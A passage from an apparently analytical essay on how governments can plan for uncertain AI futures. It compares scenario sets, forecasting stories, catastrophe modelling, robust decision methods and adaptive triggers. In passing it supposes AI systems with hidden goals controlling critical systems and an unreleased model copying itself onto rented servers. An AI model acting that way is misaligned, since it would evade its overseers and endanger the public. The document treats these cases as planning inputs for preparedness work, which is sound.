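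| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Countries race each other, and AI systems with hidden goals control critical systems |

The first two scenarios share a level of AI capability, as do the next two, but the consequences differ greatly within each pair. A department that knew exactly how capable AI would be in 2030 would still not know how many people would need unemployment benefits.

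The office scores six uncertainties from 1 to 5, which allows 15,625 combinations, too many to write a scenario for each. For its first set, in 2023, it used five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, giving 32 combinations. It removed the implausible and inconsistent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 update keeps this general approach but rewrites every scenario and adds one, Augmented Growth, to balance the risks with more of the opportunities.

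Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD, concentrate on capability. They describe four trajectories and illustrate each with AI's 50% time horizon on software tasks in mid-2030:

- **Progress Stalls:** the time horizon doubles once more and stops at about four hours.
- **Progress Slows:** each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, and the horizon reaches two days.
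- **Progress Continues:** the horizon keeps doubling every seven months and reaches about a month.
- **Progress Accelerates:** each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and the horizon passes a month well before 2030 ends.

They compare a stall to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off because drag increases sharply near the speed of sound. They compare a slowdown to the search for antibiotics, in which researchers made the easy discoveries first.

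The main trajectories assume that AI's different abilities keep improving at their current relative rates, but Hobbs and colleagues also describe variants in which those rates change. In "Forgetful AI", systems reason much better than today's but can't retain what they learn on the job. In "Digital-Only AI", systems remain poor at physical work. These variants matter to planners because a software company and a hospital may run into different AI limits in the same year.

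The scenario's numbers went out of date almost immediately. The paper came out on 3 February 2026 and used information up to October 2025. Later that month, METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, and even the bottom of its interval, five hours, was above the 2030 level in the Progress Stalls scenario. This is partly because the scenario's calculation starts from a horizon of 137 minutes, although the paper gives 217 minutes for GPT-5. Progress could still stall, but at a much higher level. A planner using this scenario should restart it from the best current measurement.

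The first UK set, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), had a similar problem. It is dated January 2024, but the government published it in April 2025.

In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios, not as point estimates to optimise around. Their model is military planning, in which officers prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They want governments to look for AI futures that are plausible, have serious consequences and would be hard to handle, especially those nobody has prepared for. They say that planning for the harder futures often produces tools that also work in the easier ones.

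A plan for a harder future also works for an easier one when the easier one is a milder version of the same problem, but it can fail when the problem is different. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of pandemic influenza, which topped the UK's list of national risks from 2008 to 2020. The UK's preparations for it did not anticipate a virus that people without symptoms could spread, as they did with Covid-19. Similarly, a plan for extremely capable AI held by three companies might be little use against moderately capable AI that anyone can download.

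### A forecast written as a story

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells one detailed story about superhuman AI, with two endings. The team wrote down its best guess, with predictive accuracy as its stated goal, whereas the UK and OECD teams tried to make their scenarios differ from one another. The *AI 2027* team wrote each period as a continuation of the one before, then discarded the draft and started again. It also drew on about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

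Readers can grade a story like *AI 2027* against events, as two of its writers have done. Writing out every step also forces writers to notice questions that a summary would skip, such as what a government would do if it learned that a company had automated its research. But a plan that works in *AI 2027* has been tested against only one possible future.

A detailed story is also less likely than it feels. If a story contains ten developments and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has about an 11% chance. Adding an eleventh can only lower that figure, but it may make the story more convincing by explaining how one event leads to another. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) demonstrated this effect with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic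 relations the following year. Another group gave a higher chance to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension, although that combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone.

The title of *AI 2027* caused a related misunderstanding. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at publication, while their median dates were somewhat later. (They have revised their dates several times since.) Both statements can be true of one forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the rest over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but she gives only a 30% chance of arrival by the end of that year, and her median falls in 2029. A planner who took 2027 as her median would be two years too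 early.

### Whether to put probabilities on scenarios

The Government Office for Science says the likelihood of its scenarios is out of scope, and Hobbs and colleagues say the uncertainty makes likelihoods hard to assign. Mengesha and colleagues add that weighting scenarios by probability brings back the prediction problem that scenarios are meant to avoid. Once one scenario is rated most likely, an organisation may prepare for it and neglect the rest.

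Some sets of scenarios can't be assigned probabilities. The UK office says the real future will include elements of all five scenarios, so nobody could say in 2030 which one had come true. A planner who wants probabilities needs a set of scenarios where exactly one must happen, such as four ranges for the time horizon at the end of 2030.

When planners don't give scenarios explicit weights, the make-up of the set becomes the weighting, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a team writes ten scenarios, and six of them describe very capable AI because those were more interesting to write. Measure A helps only in those six, and measure B only in the other four. A team that counts scenarios will choose A. But if the six together have a 10% chance and the other four have 90%, B is nine times as likely to be useful.

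Readers also supply their own probabilities, often by treating the middle of the set as the forecast. The OECD set encourages this. Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine experts, whose expectations for 2030 matched the middle scenarios, Progress Slows and Progress Continues, though all nine thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible. Progress Continues is slower than the recent trend, although its name makes it sound like the default. It assumes that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, whereas METR's figure since 2023 is 131 days. The paper also counts every hour of a calendar month, so its month-long task takes 730 hours, more than four times the 167 working hours in a month of full-time work. Even so, starting from 16 hours in May 2026 and doubling every 131 days, AI would reach 730 hours in spring 2028, about two years earlier than in the scenario.

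The acceleration scenario is just as sensitive to its assumptions. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% speed-up relatively arbitrary. They calculate that the scenario would occur in 2027 with a 30% speed-up per doubling, but not until 2034 with a 3% speed-up. A planner given only the label "accelerates" would not know which of these to prepare for.

Ezra Karger and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI experts and superforecasters how likely each of three rates of AI progress was, and what would happen to the economy under each. The answers show whether people disagree about the rate of progress or about its economic effects. In an invented example, one economist gives slow, moderate and rapid progress chances of 30%, 50% and 20%, and expects yearly growth of 2%, 2.5% and 5% respectively. Her overall forecast is 2.85%. A second economist gives the same three rates chances of 20%, 30% and 50%.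 He agrees with her about growth under slow and moderate progress but expects only 3.4% under rapid progress, so his overall forecast is also 2.85%. News of faster AI progress should raise her forecast much more than his, which someone who had seen only the two totals would not expect.

People who disagree about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios are partly talking about different tasks. A team looking for weaknesses in a plan should include futures it considers unlikely, and arguing about their probabilities first may lead it to drop them. A team dividing a budget between measures that help in different futures has to give some futures more weight than others. Basing those weights on rough probabilities is better than setting them by accident, because colleagues can criticise the probabilities.

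### Joining imagined events to estimated losses

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes splitting scenario planning between two teams. One team writes detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes. Insurance underwriters then estimate how likely such events are and how much damage they would do. Decision-makers receive a summary, and the teams repeat the process.

The template for this kind of planning is an existing American exercise on terrorism insurance. In 2024 the government asked insurers to imagine a car bomb spreading radioactive material over part of Atlanta. It specified the street corner, the time, the wind and the affected area, and the insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. No such attack had ever happened, so they could not base their estimates on past claims.

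Carpenter and colleagues sort possible catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those that people have imagined but that have not occurred, and those that have occurred. An analyst who uses only historical losses gives the first two groups no weight. Inventing scenarios moves events from the first group to the second, where underwriters can price them.

In the simplest version of their model, catastrophes arrive at random at a constant average rate, and each causes a loss of random size. If *N*(*t*) is the number of events up to time *t* and *Z*ᵢ is the loss from event *i*, the total loss is

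*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ, with *n* = *N*(*t*)

When the size of the losses doesn't depend on how often the events occur, the average yearly loss is the yearly rate of events multiplied by the average loss per event. Suppose underwriters think an AI-assisted attack would shut down a national payment network once every 50 years on average, at an average cost of $4 billion. The average loss is then $80 million a year, and the chance of at least one such attack in ten years is about 18%. Estimates based only on the historical record would have been zero for both.

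The 50-year frequency is much harder to estimate than the $4 billion loss. Insurers know which buildings they cover in Atlanta, and in the terrorism exercise they have to estimate only losses. Underwriters usually estimate frequencies from past claims, but here they would have none. A constant rate is also doubtful for AI, because new models may make an attack easier every few months. Carpenter and colleagues extend their model to risks that change over time, but the underwriters would still have to estimate the change.

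They also expect detail to help, because a story that lists each cause and each chance to prevent the harm lets underwriters see how much has to go wrong, which could restrain excessive pessimism. Tversky and Kahneman's result suggests that detail might instead make the catastrophe seem likelier. Using underwriters who didn't write the story gives some protection against this, since they have no stake in it. The underwriters should also price the broad type of event, because the exact story, with its specific date and place, will almost certainly never happen.

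### From scenarios to a list of capabilities

Many scenario reports end with the scenarios, but Mengesha and colleagues also work out what a government would have to be able to do. Suppose an unreleased AI model copies itself onto rented servers. Without estimating how likely this is, officials can determine who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what legal power it would have to make the server company switch the machines off.

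The first step is to build a library of scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues chose four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power through AI, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each kind, they fixed three yes-or-no features in advance and looked for a scenario to match every combination. For cyberattacks, the features are whether someone intends the harm, whether few or many actors have the capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. Three features give eight combinations for each kind of crisis, so a full library would contain 32 scenarios, but the paper reports 28 in one place and 29 in another.

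Next they listed 65 capabilities, each consisting of an action and a target, such as cutting off access to an AI system already in use. For each capability and scenario, a rater answers the following questions:

- Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?
- How much would it help, on a three-point scale?
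- How much harm would it do to others, on a three-point scale?

Rating 65 capabilities against 28 scenarios involves 1,820 pairs and up to 9,100 answers from a single rater. The team had time to assess only 13 capabilities, each at most twice, and its own members did the rating. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that language models could take over some of this work once someone has checked their ratings against experts' ratings.

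In this small trial, the gap between the capabilities a scenario required and those a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power. It was smaller for biological threats (38%) and cyberattacks (36%), where existing agencies could do more. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them.

Coordination ranked first under nearly every method of setting priorities. Mengesha and colleagues therefore recommend two inexpensive steps: deciding in advance which institution leads in each kind of crisis, and checking its working relationships with AI companies and allied regulators. Both seem sensible, but the ranking adds little support for them, because almost any crisis needs coordination. When the team counted only capabilities that could change the course of a crisis without serious harm to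 others, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for cutting off deployed AI systems.

The team also compared its library of crises with the UK government's five futures. Every crisis could occur in at least two of them, but few fit the Slow Burn future. The list of capabilities is therefore most useful to a government that thinks rapid progress is a serious possibility.

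### What the scenarios leave out

A set of scenarios can miss what actually happens, and planners may not notice because the set looks complete. Mengesha and colleagues describe the 15 scenarios that American emergency planners adopted in the 2000s, 12 of them about terrorism. Officials used the scenarios to draw up a national list of capabilities, which favoured responses to terrorism long after the threats had changed.

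Fixing the features in advance, as Mengesha and colleagues did, would have exposed that imbalance. But it cannot reveal a feature that nobody thought of, and they accept that another team would have chosen different ones. All four of their categories are also disasters, so the library doesn't cover how a government should prepare for AI that falls short of investors' expectations.

The AI sets have similar gaps. In the UK set, even the lowest capability score describes systems substantially more capable than those of 2026, so a department can't use the set to test a plan against a complete stall. Sarma and colleagues say that a long stagnation would substantially change the outlook, but they don't develop that scenario in detail, though Hobbs and colleagues think the evidence is too weak to dismiss it. The Government Office for Science also notes that its scenarios generally assume that more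 capable AI leads to wider use. But AI could become very capable while laws, costs or public distrust keep most organisations from using it. This happens in the tax authority's bottom-right future, which a department relying only on the UK set might not consider.

Evidence that people use scenarios is much easier to find than evidence that scenarios improve their decisions. The UK office reports that departments have used its first set of scenarios widely to test policies, which shows demand. Some evidence suggests that scenarios can make judgment worse. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reports exercises in which experts worked through many possible futures for a country. The probabilities they assigned then added up to more than 100%, because each future seemed more plausible once they had imagined it in detail. The open-minded experts, who usually forecast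 better, made this mistake more often.

Tetlock's result is a reason to be wary of probabilities from people who have just spent a day working with scenarios. It doesn't settle whether those people make better plans. A government could test this by giving scenarios to a randomly chosen half of its policy teams. Years later, judges who don't know which teams had the scenarios would compare how well the plans suited what happened. For AI, some of the results might come within two or three years.

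## Choosing strategies that hold up across futures

A planner who tests her options against several scenarios usually finds that no option is best in all of them. She could choose the one that does best in the most likely future, but forecasters may disagree about which future that is. Or she could look for a robust strategy, one that does acceptably well across many plausible futures.

### Robust Decision Making

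Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed a method for finding such strategies around the turn of the millennium. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, argues that relying on predictions can be counterproductive, and sometimes dangerous, when the world is changing fast. Planners usually start with a forecast and look for the best response to it. Lempert starts with a plan and looks for the futures in which it fails. The method has five steps:

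1. The people involved agree on their goals, their options and what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run each option through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, changing the assumptions each time.
3. They look for the conditions that separate the runs in which an option fails from those in which it succeeds.
4. They change the option to cope with those conditions and test it again.
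5. The decision-makers weigh what each version would cost them against the failures it avoids.

Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe how this worked for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing part of Southern California. The agency's 2005 plan relied on large increases in groundwater pumping and water recycling, and did not account for climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 simulated futures. The agency counted the plan as failing if its total cost, including the cost of water shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate, which happened in about 120 of the futures.

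The plan did poorly when three things happened together: rainfall fell by at least 10%, the amount of rain reaching the aquifers fell by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. If any of the three was missing, the plan did reasonably well. The analysts found that checking every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and acting if the gap grew too large, cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose this version and added more recycling and more storage of water from wet years, which left 25 failures. Making every improvement at the start would have removed almost all the failures but been harder to carry out.

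The analysts chose the simulated futures to cover a range of assumptions, without judging how likely each one was, so the remaining 25 failures don't amount to a 12.5% chance of failure. Lempert and colleagues say the analysis helped the agency win support for its plan, even from customers who doubted climate change. That support is a benefit, but it is weaker evidence for the method than a record of plans that turned out well.

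In another case, testing many assumptions reversed an official estimate. In 2007, the US Congress was considering renewing a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but both assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that the guarantee would save taxpayers money at almost any other level of compensation.

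### What exists for AI

RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) names water, energy and coastal resilience as areas where RAND uses the method. There seems to be no completed study of this kind for AI policy. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a project proposal on LessWrong, reports finding no such modelling in AI governance and suggests building a shared model that generates tens of thousands of futures. Each policy organisation would adapt the model to test its own plans. The proposal warns that organisations using the same model may all overlook the same thing.

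A more basic difficulty is that analysts have little data to build the model from. Hydrologists can measure how much rain reaches an aquifer, but nobody has comparable measurements of how much damage a dangerous AI system would do to a country that had prepared for it, or to one that hadn't. A large model could still show which assumptions a policy depends on, but running it ten thousand times won't make a guess about the size of the damage more accurate.

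Planners can use part of the method without a computer. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, argues that methods like Lempert's mainly help people structure a decision, by working out which options and futures to consider. Decision theorists usually start after someone has done that work. Helgeson's example is a study of Boston's reservoirs. The analysts started by asking which combinations of temperature and rainfall would push the system's reliability below 95%, rather than with a detailed climate forecast. This divided all possible climates into "too dry" and "wet enough". Scientists can estimate the chance of "too dry" more credibly than they can forecast a particular climate, although the category combines mild and severe shortages.

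A government could divide AI futures in the same way, by asking whether a dangerous capability will arrive before its preparations are ready. It might be able to judge this even if it cannot tell whether the capability will arrive in 2034 or 2041.

### A worked example

Suppose a government is worried about a dangerous capability that no AI system has yet. The capability might arrive in one year, in five years, or not within fifteen. The government can wait, build the capacity to evaluate AI systems and respond to emergencies, or impose full safeguards now. The table gives invented costs in billions of dollars, including the cost of the measures and any damage they fail to prevent.

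| | One year | Five years | Not within fifteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Build capacity | 40 | 15 | 5 |
| Full safeguards now | 20 | 20 | 30 |

Each option is the cheapest in one of the futures. The government can compare them by calculating regret, which is the cost of the option it chose minus the cost of the cheapest option for the future that occurs. If it waits and the capability arrives in a year, it pays 100 when it could have paid 20, so its regret is 80.

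| | One year | Five years | Not within fifteen | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 80 | 25 | 0 | 80 |
| Build capacity | 20 | 0 | 5 | **20** |
| Full safeguards now | 0 | 5 | 30 | 30 |

The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is building capacity. Lempert's method doesn't require this rule. He and his colleagues look for options with small regret across a wide range of futures and don't insist on protecting against the worst one.

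The government reached this answer without using any probabilities, but it can check which probabilities would have led to the same choice. Suppose only the first and third futures are possible, and the first has probability *p*. The expected costs are then:

- Wait: 100*p*
- Build capacity: 5 + 35*p*
- Full safeguards now: 30 − 10*p*

Building capacity is cheaper than waiting if *p* is above about 8%, and cheaper than full safeguards if *p* is below about 56%. Two advisers who put the chance at 10% and 50% should therefore both recommend building capacity, even though they disagree greatly about AI.

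If the five-year future is impossible, building capacity has the lowest expected cost only when the chance of the one-year future is below 20%. But if the five-year future has a 50% chance, building capacity has the lowest expected cost however the government divides the remaining 50% between the other two futures.

The government should also look for the conditions under which its choice fails, as RAND did for the water agency. Building capacity loses to full safeguards under minimax regret if its cost in the one-year future is more than 50 instead of 40. That could easily happen if the government needs two years to hire and train its evaluators. The government might improve this option by drafting emergency rules first, since officials can finish those in months.

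Other rules that use no probabilities can give a different answer. A very cautious government that compared only the highest cost of each option (100 for waiting, 40 for building capacity and 30 for full safeguards) would choose full safeguards. So a planner who calls a strategy "robust" should say which rule she used.

### How an option nobody chooses can change the decision

Now suppose someone proposes an emergency halt to the training of large AI models. If the capability was a year away, the benefits of the halt would offset the disruption, and its net cost would be 0. In each of the other futures, its net cost would be 60. The other options cost the same as before, but the lowest possible net cost in the one-year future falls from 20 to 0, so every existing option has 20 more regret in that future.

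| | Largest regret before | Largest regret after |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 80 | 100 |
| Build capacity | **20** | 40 |
| Full safeguards now | 30 | **30** |
| Emergency halt | | 60 |

The government now chooses full safeguards. It rejects the halt, but the proposal has changed its choice between the other two policies. A lobbyist who wanted full safeguards could get them by proposing a halt that she knew nobody would accept.

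Regret measures something officials care about. If a halt was available and the capability arrived a year later, people would ask why the government hadn't chosen the halt. But a government that wants to limit damage rather than embarrassment has no reason to change its policy because of an option it would never take.

### Accepting "good enough"

In *Tough enough?* (2020), Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a way to avoid this problem. They examine robust satisficing, the rule of choosing whatever gives acceptable results across the widest range of possibilities. Researchers who use Lempert's method usually define "acceptable" as low regret, partly because decision-makers don't want to look foolish in retrospect. Under that definition, adding a new option can change which of the old ones are acceptable. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed standard. If the government accepts any cost up to 40,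 building capacity and full safeguards are both acceptable in all three futures, whether or not anyone has proposed a halt.

They add that a fixed standard suits catastrophes better than regret does, because if a disaster that nothing could have prevented made the planet uninhabitable, regret would be zero.

Mogensen and Thorstad compare the choice between policies to an election to explain why a planner might look for acceptable results instead of the best ones. Each voter represents one set of probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a climate policy that combines taxes and subsidies, and 40% prefer taxes alone. If someone then proposes two versions of the combined policy, its supporters may split 30–30, and taxes alone will win with 40%. This wouldn't happen if voters could approve every policy they found acceptable, because supporters of one combined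 version would probably approve the other too.

A planner using this rule still has to choose the standard. If the government in the example lowers its limit from 40 to 35, only full safeguards are acceptable in all three futures. The rule might also let her choose a policy that meets the standard but is worse than another in every future. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that she can treat the standard as a minimum and use other grounds to choose among the policies that meet it. They admit a larger difficulty, which is that some other voting method might be better still and need no standard.

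They also say that the method is too new to have a track record on decisions whose effects take decades to appear. For now, it has to be judged on whether its reasoning is sound.

### How probabilities come back in

Lempert designed his method for deep uncertainty, where people can't settle the probabilities. But counting the futures in which an option succeeds still gives each future a weight, just as counting scenarios does.

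The strategy that is acceptable in the most futures can change with how an analyst divides those futures, even if nothing about AI changes. Suppose the government sets its limit at 25. Building capacity is acceptable in the five-year and fifteen-year futures, and full safeguards are acceptable in the one-year and five-year futures, so they tie. If the analyst splits the fifteen-year future ("not within fifteen years") into "in about twenty years" and "never", and the costs stay the same, building capacity wins by three futures to two. If she instead splits the one-year future into "within six months" and "in six to twelve months", full safeguards win by three to two.

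Counting sets of probabilities instead of futures doesn't clearly solve this. Martin Starr, whose work influenced Lempert's, proposed choosing the option that is best under the largest share of possible probability assignments. In the original three-option example, building capacity has the lowest expected cost for about 63% of the ways to divide the probability among the three futures. Full safeguards have the lowest for about 36%, and waiting for about 1%. But calculating the shares this way assumes that every division is equally likely. Mogensen and Thorstad cite the statistician Leonard Savage's objection that anyone who gives probabilities to probabilities can average them. Here the average is one-third for each future, so a planner who accepts those weights has still assigned definite probabilities to the futures.

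Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that a planner could answer the objection by denying that any single set of probabilities is correct, in which case the shares don't measure the chance that any of them is. This reply doesn't work for a planner who counts futures, since exactly one future will occur. They find the objection harder to escape when planners count futures, which is the more common way to use Lempert's method.

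A planner who uses minimax regret compares strategies by their largest regret in any future, so listing the same future twice makes no difference, but leaving one out can change the choice. If the government ignores the possibility that the capability won't arrive within fifteen years, full safeguards beat building capacity because their largest regret is only 5, compared with 20.

With two options and two futures, minimax regret can be equivalent to assuming even odds. Suppose a safeguard costs *C* and completely prevents a loss of *L*. If a government buys it and the danger never appears, its regret is *C*. If it doesn't buy it and the danger does appear, its regret is *L* − *C*. Minimax regret therefore favours the safeguard whenever *C* is less than half of *L*. A government that gave the danger a 50% chance and compared expected costs would make the same choice.

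People who use these methods know that choosing which futures to consider takes judgement. In a discussion of *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the post's author accepts the objection about arbitrary choices and agrees that extremely unrealistic worst cases would be counterproductive. The author still thinks methods for selecting scenarios combined with judgement are better than the default way of making policy.

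### The case for using expected costs

The philosopher John Broome, who has written about climate policy, accepts that the evidence doesn't settle the probabilities. His advice, as Mogensen and Thorstad report, is still to "do your best with probabilities and values" and maximise expected value. In the example, that means choosing the option with the lowest expected cost.

A planner who follows this advice responds to evidence. Suppose again that only the first and third futures are possible, and new research lowers the chance of the first from 30% to 1%. The expected cost of waiting falls to 1, compared with 5.35 for building capacity, so she should now wait. Under minimax regret she would build capacity in both cases, because the rule ignores how likely each future is. If the government faced a hundred unrelated dangers like this one, each with a 1% chance, its expected total cost would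 be 535 if it always built capacity and 100 if it always waited.

Adding the emergency halt to her options changes her choice only if the halt itself has the lowest expected cost. With two possible futures, that requires a chance above 60% that the capability will arrive in a year.

The usual objection is that a policy based on a best guess may do very badly if the guess is wrong. If the one-year future has a 5% chance, waiting has an expected cost of 5, compared with 6.75 for building capacity. But if 30% was the better estimate, the expected cost of waiting is 14.5 higher than that of building capacity. It seems foolish to take that risk to save 1.75.

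Someone who uses expected costs can agree, and can average over the possible estimates as a forecaster averages over models. If she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that 30% is a better estimate than 5%, her overall probability should be 10%. At that probability, building capacity has the lower expected cost.

This answer doesn't help a planner who can't say how much weight to give 30%. But if every probability she finds plausible lies between about 8% and 56%, she can build capacity without settling on one. Lempert and colleagues recommend much the same approach when they ask what someone would have to believe to choose one option over another. The two approaches conflict mainly when the plausible probabilities lie on both sides of a break-even point. A government will then probably learn more by debating the costs and probabilities near that point than by adopting a rule that hides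 them.

### Whether preparing too little costs more than preparing too much

Many people argue that governments should give extra weight to the possibility that very powerful AI will arrive early, because being unprepared would be worse than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues set out both sides of this argument in their RAND report.

The case for extra weight is that an unprepared government could face severe harm if such AI arrived in the early 2030s. Companies might deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards, and regulation might be chaotic. If the AI didn't arrive until 2050, a government that had prepared would have paid early for technical staff, evaluators and monitoring, but it could use them in the meantime.

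The case against preparation is that it takes money from present problems and useful applications of AI. Early rules may also do harm by favouring large companies that can afford to comply, concentrating power by restricting open-source models, and getting in the way of AI tools for defence. They may discourage research too, and nobody can count the discoveries lost as a result. Sarma and colleagues think people easily underestimate these drawbacks because they are spread out and slow to appear, whereas a disaster is vivid.

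The first argument works well for hiring evaluators but much less well for strict rules, which leave nothing useful behind if they turn out to be unnecessary. Probabilities still matter even when the regrets are unequal. In the worked example, waiting has a regret of 80 if the capability arrives in a year, and full safeguards have a regret of 30 if it doesn't arrive within fifteen. If these were the only options and futures, full safeguards would have lower expected regret only if the chance of the one-year future were above about 27%. With equal regrets, the threshold would be 50%. The unequal regrets lower it considerably, but a forecaster who puts the chance at 5% should still wait. A planner who also raises her probability of early arrival because it would be so harmful is counting that harm twice.

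### Measures useful on any timeline

Sarma and colleagues recommend looking for measures that are valuable whether very powerful AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a completely different technology. They suggest different ones for different groups:

- **Governments:** technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track trends in capability, and forums for international coordination.
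- **AI developers:** safety research and evaluation.
- **Research funders:** better forecasting methods and better measurements of capability.

These measures mostly build institutions and skills, which remain useful if AI develops in unexpected ways. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) similarly recommends giving policymakers the capacity to act early and to expand their response. Other policies make sense only on some timelines. Sarma and colleagues say that aggressive near-term safety requirements assume early arrival, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs assumes a later one. They warn that even governments that wait need to start early on retraining programmes and unemployment insurance, because these take years to set up.

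People with opposing forecasts support some of the same measures, and such agreement is a useful test of robustness. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, November 2025) brought together people from the *AI 2027* team and two of the best-known sceptics of rapid transformation. According to an AI-generated abstract of the paper, their shared recommendations include transparency from developers, independent audits and government capacity to track AI. Neither side had to change its forecast to support these measures.

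"Useful on any timeline" slightly overstates the case because, as Sarma and colleagues acknowledge, many of these preparations may not be ready in time if human-level AI arrives between 2026 and 2029. They therefore want governments to start immediately and put the quickest measures first. A measure that is useful in every future can still be a poor use of money, depending on whether a government hires, say, fifty evaluators or five thousand.

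Whether a measure is robust also depends on what people want. Sarma and colleagues say the United States should support domestic AI research and infrastructure continuously, whatever it believes about timelines. That follows if the aim is to stay ahead of other countries. Someone who thinks faster progress makes AI more dangerous would consider the same spending harmful if powerful AI is close.

### How "robust" can justify almost anything

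Sarma and colleagues warn that the argument from unequal costs can justify almost any level of precautionary spending, because someone can always point to a possible catastrophe. Minimax regret has this fault in an extreme form. If a safeguard would completely prevent a $50 million loss, a government using the rule would pay up to $25 million for it, even if the chance of the loss was one in a million. The spending it can justify grows in proportion to the loss an advocate imagines.

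Opponents of regulation can use the same trick to justify delay. Suppose one adds to the original example a fourth future in which the capability never arrives and early measures drive AI companies abroad. In this future, waiting costs 0, building capacity costs 90 and full safeguards cost 150. The largest regrets are now 80 for waiting, 90 for building capacity and 150 for full safeguards, so waiting wins.

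A planner can deal with both kinds of exaggeration by calculating how likely the added future must be to change which option has the lowest expected cost. If the original three futures are equally likely, the fourth would need a chance of about 23% before waiting became cheaper than building capacity. The opponent should have to explain why the chance is that high. Likewise, an advocate who wants to spend $25 million on the safeguard should have to show that the $50 million loss is at least 50% likely.

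## Plans that change when evidence arrives

If a government can't agree on how likely a dangerous AI capability is, it can start with measures that are useful either way, such as hiring evaluators, and decide now what evidence would make it do more. Planners call this adaptive planning.

Suppose the government worries about AI systems that can break into power grids. It chooses signs to watch, such as the results of independent hacking tests. Then it sets a trigger, an observation that starts a planned action. For example, if an AI system completes a week-long hacking project in such a test, electricity companies must disconnect certain control systems from the internet within 90 days. The government also schedules reviews of the plan, since the tests will go out of date. If officials left all of this until after the test result, they would be arguing about what the result means and who should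 pay while AI systems kept improving.

### What waiting is worth

An adaptive plan delays expensive measures, which helps only if the planner learns something useful in time. In the earlier example, a $3 million safeguard would prevent a $10 million loss. If the chance of the loss is 30%, the planner's average cost is $3 million whether or not she buys the safeguard. Now suppose she can wait for a test that is equally likely to move her probability to 10% or to 50%. At 10% she would go without the safeguard, at an average cost of $1 million, and at 50% she would buy it for $3 million. Her average cost falls to $2 million, so the test is worth up to $1 million to her.

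If the safeguard cost only $500,000, she would buy it after either result, and waiting would gain her nothing.

Waiting can also be a mistake if the loss may come first. Let *h* be the chance that the loss, if it happens at all, comes before she has the test result. Waiting then costs her 2 + 1.75*h* million dollars on average, which is less than the $3 million cost of buying at once only if *h* is below 57%.

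Some decisions become irreversible before any harm occurs. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download can't recall it, even if a test a month later gives a worrying result. Most safeguards also take time to put in place. If a safeguard takes a year and the evidence for it arrives six months before the danger, it will be ready six months too late.

### How early a trigger has to be

A planner can work out how far below the dangerous level to put a trigger. Suppose an ability becomes dangerous at level *T* and doubles every *D* months, and the safeguard takes *L* months to put in place. If the trigger is at level *A*, the ability will have grown to *A* × 2^(*L*/*D*) by the time the safeguard works. To keep that at or below *T*, she needs

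*A* = *T* / 2^(*L*/*D*)

The safety margin is therefore a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*). The table shows this margin for a hypothetical case in which AI becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 167 hours, a month of full-time work.

| Doubling time | Margin for a six-month lead time | Margin for a one-year lead time | Trigger for a one-year lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8 | 3.3 | 51 hours |
| 4 months | 2.8 | 8 | 21 hours |
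| 89 days | 4.1 | 17 | 10 hours |

In February 2026, METR already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours. A government that needed a year to prepare and expected the horizon to double every 89 days should have started before then.

Halving the lead time reduces the margin to its square root. If a government drafts its emergency rules now, so that it needs six months instead of twelve to put them into effect, it can wait for much stronger evidence before using them.

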